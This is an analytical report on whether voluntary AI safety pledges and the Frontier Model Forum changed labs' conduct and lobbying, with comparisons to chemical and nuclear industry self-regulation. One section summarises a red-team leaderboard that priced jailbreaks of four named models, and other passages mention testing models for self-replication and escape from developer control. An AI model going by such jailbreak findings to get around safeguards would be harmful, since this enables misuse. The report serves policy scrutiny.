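First-round signers averaged 69.0% and second-round signers 44.6%, so signing early might explain the gap as well as membership does. The two are hard to separate because the first round consisted of Inflection and the six companies that became Forum members. Inflection, which never joined the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the second-round average. This suggests that signing early had little effect by itself.

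But Inflection is a bad test case. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. It was also the only first-round signer that did not reply when MIT Technology Review asked that year how the companies had kept their promises. A company that has just lost most of its employees is unlikely to publish many safety reports, whatever coalitions it belongs to. Still, only Inflection and Google earned a point from the scorers for empowering a trust and safety team.

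Company size explains little of the difference in scores. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. IBM and Nvidia, also very large, scored 53% and 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores, with far fewer employees than any of these companies.

The type of business probably matters more than coalition membership. Red-teaming for biological weapons and protecting model weights are natural tasks for a company that trains powerful general models. They make much less sense for Palantir, or for Scale AI, which red-teams other developers' models but described no such tests of its own. Since the Forum admits only frontier developers, comparing members with other signers largely means comparing frontier developers with everyone else. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for giving such different companies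 the same list of promises.

Some of the members' safety practices are also older than both the promises and the Forum. In 2018, Google researchers proposed model cards, which are short documents describing a model's intended uses and limits. The Alignment Research Center had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by March 2023, and OpenAI launched its bug bounty that April. These companies would have earned several of their points by continuing their existing practices, even if they had signed nothing.

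The Forum's four founders averaged 78%, compared with 67% for Amazon and Meta, which joined later. Longer membership may have helped the founders, or the companies with the best habits may have founded the Forum. Scores from early 2023 would help decide between these explanations, but nobody produced any.

All of this evidence concerns what companies disclose. According to the scoring notes, Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it published nothing showing that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Adobe missed the same point for a similar reason. Either company may have tested its models as carefully as Amazon, which got the point. Forum members employ people who write long technical reports for officials and researchers, and such reports earn points in a study like this one.

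The researchers assessed companies' claims for themselves. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the scorers rejected this because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Rishi Bommasani, one of the four researchers, led an earlier index that ranked AI developers by transparency and was involved in the EU's code of practice. A team with that background probably thinks a company should prove in public that it has kept its word. That standard is reasonable for a public promise, but it is stricter than what the companies had agreed to.

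### Promises that members missed

The White House text lists a model's ability to copy itself among the risks that red-teaming should cover. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not specifically test for it, but said that it assessed its models' autonomous cyber abilities, which could be considered a precursor. Those assessments address only part of the risk, because a model that cannot break into computers would be less able to spread but might still copy itself to a server that somebody had rented for it. Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic the point for covering all the listed risks, so four of the six Forum members did not get it.

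Google missed a promise about publication. The companies had agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on all significant new models within the text's scope. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card. It said the release was experimental and a card would follow when the model became generally available. A short card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. By then Google had opened the model to free users of its chatbot, so it was widely accessible despite the "experimental" label. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments as well. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

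OpenAI had a better excuse when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025. It said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and its July 2023 promise to publish reports covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. The weakness of such a rule is that the developer decides which of its models count.

These lapses do not show that members are worse than other companies, because journalists and campaigners watch the leading labs most closely and are more likely to catch lapses there. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments but is not a Forum member, took about six weeks to publish a model card after releasing Grok 4 in July 2025, twice as long as Google took.

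A company can also score well despite a poor testing process. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week in 2024. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the Post. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. They followed their own rules, scoring a newer model, o1, from OpenAI's own publications. But a reader who took the score as a description of how OpenAI tests its models would have been misled about 2024. The Transformer article includes a disclosure that its author's partner works at Google DeepMind.

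### Grades for the safety frameworks

Comparing written safety frameworks means comparing companies that are more alike, since most companies that have written one develop advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. These cover how a company finds risks, decides which are acceptable, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for these tasks. The criteria are based partly on standards from aviation and nuclear power, so low scores were to be expected from such a young industry.

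Anthropic, a Forum member, had the highest-scoring framework at 34%, and Cohere, which is not a member, had the lowest at 8%. The median was 18%, and even the highest score was low. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore cannot be due to the difficulty of the science, because another company had already written down something better.

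The gap between the median company and a company that adopted all the best practices was largest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the combined best practices would earn 75%. Most companies scored zero on whether they have an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75% on that criterion, while Microsoft, a founder of the Forum, got 25%, the same as Cohere and G42, which are not members. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tend to use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether they have kept the promise.

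Stelling and colleagues graded the text of companies' frameworks and acknowledge that the companies may not follow them. Anthropic ranked first in a year when its bioweapon filters were off for contractors.

The graders all worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes formal risk management for AI. Their criteria adapt a scheme that Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors, proposed with others earlier in 2025. A company that managed its risks well in some other way would lose points. But the paper gives its reasoning and the relevant quotations for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can challenge the specific basis for it.

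### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more kinds of evidence. Its July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades.

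| Company | Forum member | Answered the survey | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | No | No | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | No | 0.33 | F |

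The four Forum members took the first four places and averaged 2.07, against 0.64 for the other five. But three of those five are Chinese companies, which work under different laws and have less reason to publish safety documents in the style Western reviewers know. The institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation to reduce this problem. The other two are Mistral, which is French, and xAI, so the only American control group is a single company, which is too few for a good comparison.

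The comparison between xAI and Meta over time is more informative. In the previous edition, from December 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. xAI and another company outside the Forum were ahead of Meta, which had been a member for a year and a half. By July, Meta ranked fourth and xAI seventh, though neither had joined or left the Forum. Meta had published a fuller safety framework as American and European legal deadlines approached, and xAI had, for the first time, failed to return the survey. Since neither company's membership changed, it can't explain the change in ranking, although membership may have helped Meta write the new framework.

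The survey also favours companies that cooperate with the institute. The five that answered it ranked in the top five. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers evidence they lacked for the other companies. Companies deserve some credit for being open to critics, but a careful company that ignored the survey would look less careful than it is.

The institute campaigns on AI as well as grading companies. It organised the 2023 pause letter and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and one of the index's indicators records whether a company has endorsed that statement. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group whose lawyer received OpenAI's subpoena at home. OpenAI still came second, and the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. But it keeps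 individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether any reviewer was unusually harsh. SaferAI also supplied evidence for the index's section on safety frameworks, so the two sets of grades overlap. Their agreement that Anthropic leads should therefore count for less than agreement between two separate investigations would.

The index finds that all four Forum members it graded (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

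Broken promises alone don't show that coalition members are less trustworthy than Mistral or DeepSeek, because a simple count favors companies that make no promises. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and has published no safety framework, so it had far fewer commitments to break.

### FAR.AI's attack on four models

The studies so far mostly grade what companies write. FAR.AI, the nonprofit whose head complained about how labs handle jailbreak reports, instead tested the labs' models by attacking them. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that reliably gets a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

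Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI estimates that breaking either model in this way would cost more than $14,000, if it is possible at all. It broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. Grok was the weakest. An attack that worked in every area cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

Google helped found the Forum and belongs to its agreement to share jailbreaks and ways of stopping them. Yet its model's safeguards were much closer to xAI's than to those of the other two founders. FAR.AI also reports that every weakness it found was of a known type, and that other developers already use defences against it. Google may not have received the relevant warnings, or may have done little about them. Only the Forum's members could say which. In either case, access to the Forum's channel was not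 enough to make Google's safeguards as strong as those of the other two founders.

Google did not break its White House commitments by releasing a model that was cheap to attack. The commitments required companies to red-team their models but set no standard for how well a model should withstand attacks. Wang and colleagues found that Google had done both internal and external red-teaming. Google scored 77% in that study and came third in the AI Safety Index, so a company can do well in such assessments while selling a model that an amateur could afford to break.

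FAR.AI tested only one model from each of four companies, three of which belong to the Forum, so its results cannot give a fair average for members or non-members. It also warns that the results do not certify the two strong models as safe, because it did not try every attack. FAR.AI has an interest in the subject, since it published its own minimum standard for safeguards with the results and tests models for developers and governments, who have more reason to want such testing if safeguards vary widely. Still, the difference between $300 and $14,000 is too large to attribute to subjective grading, and a rival tester could check it by attacking the same models.

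### Could anyone score the Paris Call?

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 politicians, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, and announced new promises. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists ten companies that signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

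Companies did not need a good safety record to sign. Mistral signed even though it had missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework and had come last in the AI Safety Index four months earlier.

In the Paris Call, the companies promised outside testing, alerts about serious incidents and ways of shutting a model down. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fitted to the kind of company making them, and open to public checking. The Paris Call does badly on all three. The companies promised outside testing only "where appropriate", so a company that skipped a test could say the test was not appropriate. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It also applies equally to OpenAI, which trains some of the world's most powerful models, and to Synthesia, which makes software for producing videos with artificial presenters.

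Another problem is that the first of the three main commitments in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is a joint one. Policymakers, researchers and developers will together establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. If no framework appears, the declaration has failed, but a scorer could not rate OpenAI below Microsoft, because each signer could truthfully say it had been waiting for the others.

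The promise to warn other signers about serious incidents is the easiest to turn into a yes-or-no indicator. A scorer could check whether the company had warned them about each serious incident that became public, and how soon. The recipients would have to confirm the warnings, and this method would miss incidents that stayed secret. Whether a company has a shutdown mechanism is also a yes-or-no question, but checking that the mechanism works would require someone inside the company, such as an embedded assessor.

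The list of signers would at least allow a better comparison than the White House commitments did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta, which belong to the same Forum and also develop frontier models, did not. A researcher could record now how all five test their models and report incidents, then check in a year whether the three signers had improved more than the other two. The answer would be rough with so few companies, and much of the starting record would have to come from the companies themselves.

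## Does membership help companies shape or avoid regulation?

Governments often collect promises from AI companies before deciding whether to pass a law, and a company may join a coalition partly to influence that decision. Under the avoidance theory, companies join to show that a law is unnecessary, so they should oppose bills that would make their own promises binding. Under the preparation theory, they join to work out common rules that a law can later impose on everyone, including careless rivals, so they should support such bills.

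Laws that match a company's earlier promises are a good test of whether it is trying to avoid regulation, because it can't easily call a requirement unreasonable after agreeing to it. The test is imperfect, since a company may accept a rule but dislike the proposed enforcement, or want Congress to write it instead of a state. A company may also appear to be preparing for regulation when it is backing a weak bill to prevent a stronger one.

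### California's first bill

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety and security protocols and be honest with the public about them. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that these protocols were similar to the frameworks Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had. So the three labs had a chance to support a binding version of their own policies.

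OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and cited the White House commitments as part of the progress being made in Washington. It also listed three bills it supported in Congress, which would have backed the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. None would have required a lab to test a model. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, because OpenAI had objected to state agencies enforcing rules about chemical and biological weapons, though it did not object to the protocols themselves.

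ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and that Meta warned the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, urged a veto and called the requirements premature.

Anthropic was more favourable. It had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they adopted many of its suggestions. They dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain and still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before a disaster. Anthropic thus accepted a duty to be honest about a safety plan it designed itself, but resisted the parts that would let officials intervene early.

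Dario Amodei gave his own account in a December 2026 post, which appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and that all of them detested it. For several weeks he spent hours a day on the bill, drafting alternative versions himself, trying to soften the industry's opposition and calling the governor. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, so the compromise failed, but that doesn't show that a stronger bill would have passed.

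Elon Musk, whose company xAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, publicly supported SB 1047, while three Forum members opposed or criticized it. This is the opposite of what the preparation theory predicts.

### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, is a closer test. His California State Senate office said in a press release that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic is the only frontier developer listed among the bill's supporters in a California State Assembly analysis. Two trade bodies opposed the bill, and three others opposed it unless legislators amended it. One of the three was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. Belonging to a trade body lets a company oppose a law without doing so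 in its own name.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued for national rules instead of a "patchwork" of state ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) includes, in its evidence on companies' positions, a letter about harmonising regulation that OpenAI had sent to Newsom in August 2025. In it, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is an unusually direct attempt to turn participation in a voluntary scheme into an exemption from a law.

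Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. The bill required little new from Anthropic. Amodei told KQED that it would require companies to be open about how they measure and test for catastrophic risks, which "Anthropic actually already does". Legislators had also softened the bill by then, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from its whistleblower protections, and allowing developers to give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for internal models instead of publishing them.

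Amodei's later account helps explain why the bill was softened. He writes that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, which became one of the inputs to the bill, but that Wiener had to compromise until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. If Amodei is right, the labs' reluctance weakened the law even where they did not openly campaign against it.

According to Amodei, after SB 53 became law Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key role in passing one in Illinois that he considers the strictest in the country. This is better evidence for the preparation theory than the endorsement of SB 53 is, because a company that wanted only a weak law could have stopped once it had one. But this account is Amodei's own, and he says the work happened mostly in private.

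### Europe's AI Act and its code

Companies were lobbying over the EU's AI Act before most of the pledges existed. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials the previous year that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. By then Altman was publicly calling for regulation. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that codes of conduct, at first without penalties, should replace binding rules for foundation models. The French lab Mistral and the German lab Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules. The European Parliament resisted the proposal, and the final Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models.

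In the summer of 2025 companies had to decide whether to sign the code of practice that accompanies those duties. Five of the Forum's six members signed. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. The signatures are weaker support for the preparation theory than they seem, because the Act binds the companies anyway and signing only makes compliance easier. Signing also showed only that Google and Mistral were willing to accept the law, not that they wanted it. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI, and Mistral signed in the same month that its chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to the Act.

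| Company | Earlier pledges | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | White House, Seoul | Cautiously favourable once amended | Endorsed | Signed |
| OpenAI | White House, Seoul | Opposed | Argued for national rules instead | Signed |
| Google | White House, Seoul | Raised concerns | Not named as a supporter | Signed |
| Meta | White House, Seoul | Raised concerns | Not named as a supporter | Refused |
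| xAI | Seoul | Musk supported it | Not named as a supporter | Signed the safety chapter only |

Four of these companies made the same pledges and belong to the Forum, yet they took different positions on almost every law. Membership is therefore a poor guide to how a company will lobby. The avoidance theory fits OpenAI's conduct in California well, since OpenAI used a pledge as an argument against a bill. The preparation theory fits Anthropic better than it fits any other company. But much of the table also fits a simpler explanation, that a company supports a rule when it already does most of what the rule requires.

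### Rival political funds

People in the industry have also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, US political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

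A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, therefore helped pay for a campaign against a politician who had made OpenAI's Seoul promise of a safety framework binding. The company may not share all of Brockman's views, but that probably would not have reassured a legislator considering a similar bill.

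Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little for its money. The fund then reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Most Republicans whom either camp backed in November's close races also lost. *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), calls the results a success for advocates of regulation but says it is unclear how much AI affected the elections to Congress.

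Groups that want more safety rules or oppose data centres outspent Leading the Future's side, with $44.4 million of super PAC spending against $27.9 million, by Gage's (2026) count in *The AI factions*. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the companies and donors on both sides as one industry that drowns out ordinary voters, and puts their combined gifts at over $180 million. Its complaint about unlimited money is reasonable whichever side spends it, but the industry's two main networks spent much of their money against each other, so the industry was not backing a single policy.

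### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Until then, outsiders had mostly seen how the company reacted to other people's bills.

Under the draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check labs' models. A lab could pay its evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal court to block the model. The court could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The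 bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. That bill would also override state laws on frontier AI. But Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft would set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If AI became more dangerous, only Congress, not the Commerce Department, could tighten the rules.

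The provisions on blocking a model drew the angriest response. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. States would also lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on labs' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

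Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded part of this. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. He said the damage thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that a government could abuse the power to halt a model.

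Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some AI disasters cannot be undone, so officials should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court. He notes that the government already did this to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and he thinks its improvised approach did lasting damage. Anthropic therefore has a legitimate reason to fear arbitrary officials, but it also has a business reason to make its models hard to block.

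In December, Amodei also argued that agencies with unlimited power over releases often grow lenient because nobody makes them follow a disciplined process, while an agency that must persuade a court tends to be more rigorous. This is plausible for routine decisions over many years, but it is a weak argument in an emergency, since the model could do its damage while the lawyers prepared their case.

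He also took responsibility for mistakes in the draft, admitted that he had not read it, and described it as less than a first draft of a full bill. This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the company's published proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A congressional aide would naturally have assumed that Anthropic wanted Congress to pass the draft.

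Amodei now promises to support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, waiting periods to slow self-improving AI, and powers to delay or block unsafe models. He says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also called for limits on the most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI will have to take a position when Congress returns to the FRONTIER Act, and the amendments they propose will be more informative about their positions than their essays are.

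### How coalitions reach governments

Coalitions can influence a law by supplying its vocabulary and thresholds. The clearest documented case is California, where Wiener's office described SB 53 as codifying the companies' commitments. Companies also borrow from laws, as Anthropic did when it copied California's damage thresholds into its federal draft. However, the labs and METR supplied most of the ideas behind safety frameworks, and there is no known documented case of a law taking a threshold from the Frontier Model Forum.

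Coalitions can also supply government with experts. The Frontier Model Forum's director has testified to Congress, and the Forum has sent federal agencies five written comments, on subjects from the misuse of biological models to the security of AI agents. It was also a founding member of a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute set up in February 2024. The Forum therefore has access to officials, but nobody has shown that its advice led an agency to change a rule.

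Voluntary promises can also give officials a reason to delay regulation. In 2024, OpenAI cited the White House commitments in opposing California's SB 1047. Newsom's veto message relied on other arguments, chiefly that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. In Europe, three governments preferred voluntary codes to a law but did not prevail. There is good evidence that companies and governments have argued for voluntary commitments over binding rules, but no documented case in which a coalition's pledge persuaded officials to drop a binding rule. Such cases would be hard to find, because an official who decides not to draft a bill leaves little record of why. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could be a more persuasive reason to wait than a pledge, since officials could point to its rules.

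### Would strict rules protect the largest labs?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Critics of the safety movement have long feared a version in which large labs use strict rules to keep out smaller ones. The argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose every developer must spend $10 million a year on audits and paperwork. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 20% for a start-up that brings in $50 million, which might give up.

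Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, cannot monitor how people use the models or switch off downloaded copies. Anthropic could comply with a rule requiring labs to be able to shut down their models, because it runs Claude on computers it controls, but an open developer could not comply for copies it had already released.

Amodei's post revived this charge. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that the post drew almost 1.9 million views and heavy criticism. One user, Alexey Fateev, asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law, and accused Amodei of seeking control over who may develop AI. Others thought he wanted to suppress the open models that threaten Anthropic's business.

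The usual reply is that the proposed rules exempt small developers. SB 1047 covered new models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Anthropic told Newsom that the bill would affect large labs "while largely exempting smaller players". SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that SB 53 puts start-ups at a disadvantage, but it is hard to see how it would for a start-up well below that limit. The exemptions do much less to address the worry about open models, because they don't help large companies that publish them.

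The largest companies' behavior also fits the theory poorly. Google, Meta and OpenAI should have welcomed SB 1047 if they had expected it to protect them from competitors. Leading the Future's camp believes that regulation entrenches incumbents, according to Gage, yet one of its biggest donors is the president of an incumbent. Anthropic fits the theory better, because a law that requires what it already does imposes costs mainly on its rivals. But most of those rivals are at least as large and can afford to comply.

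Capture through weak rules is a more realistic danger. A large lab might prefer a national law that requires little, lets it pay its own evaluator and stops the states from requiring more. Anthropic's draft had several of these features, whatever the company intended. Other large labs have reason to resist mainly the strict clauses in such a bill, so opposition to the lenient ones has to come from outside the industry. The leak helped because Anthropic had shown the draft to only a few congressional offices. Within four days of Politico publishing the text, the company agreed to rewrite the clause on state laws.

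## What makes an industry body change its members' conduct?

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can inspect or punish them. The Frontier Model Forum is weaker because it has no published penalties. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies and stockbrokers have regulated themselves for decades, and their experience gives some idea of when self-regulation works.

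### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose how much and how. As King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

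King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. They had an advantage over anyone who studies AI labs, because American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government since 1987, whether or not their owners belong to an industry association. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports, from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

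Members of Responsible Care showed no sign of improving faster than non-members. In the study's main models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the models allowed for lasting differences between companies. This is fairly strong evidence that the programme gave its members no advantage, but weak evidence that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that published only its members' results could have claimed a great success. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still reports in this way. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) gives a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, based on members' data alone.

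Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join Responsible Care. King and Lenox suspect that membership worked as insurance, since a member that had an accident could cite the programme as evidence of its care. They acknowledge that members may simply have reported their emissions more fully. In AI the selection effect seems to run the other way, because the Forum's members had better safety habits than most companies before they joined. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore understate Responsible Care's effect and overstate the Forum's.

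Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants between 1988 and 2001, a reduction of 69%. This is plausible because an accident is expensive for the company that has it, while legal emissions may cost it very little. But the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants under a second method that matched members' plants with similar ones elsewhere, so the effect may be real, but its size is too uncertain to rely on.

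King and Lenox's study helped to change the programme. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the association resisted at first but then introduced outside verification and a system for disciplining members. From 2005, independent auditors had to certify members' management systems. King saw early signs that the reforms were working.

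Studies that followed plants until 2010 were less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other companies before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, although accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a small improvement. Certification probably achieved so little because auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting and pursuing targets, not whether the targets were demanding.

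### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors saw that the public would blame them too, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes the institute's founding chairman as saying that each company was "a hostage of each other licensee".

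The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends teams that include staff from rival companies to each nuclear plant about every two years. They watch operators at work, examine equipment and records, and grade the plant from 1 to 5. The institute keeps its reports confidential, but it shows the grades to the companies' chief executives at an annual meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

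According to the institute's account of itself in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies sat on its board. A chief executive who is ashamed of a plant's grade can order changes there immediately. The Frontier Model Forum is also controlled by industry, but most of its directors work on policy or public affairs.

King and Lenox report that the institute has twice given its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors and can close them. In one case, the NRC ordered a shutdown. The institute rarely needs to do this because companies know it could report them if they ignore its inspectors.

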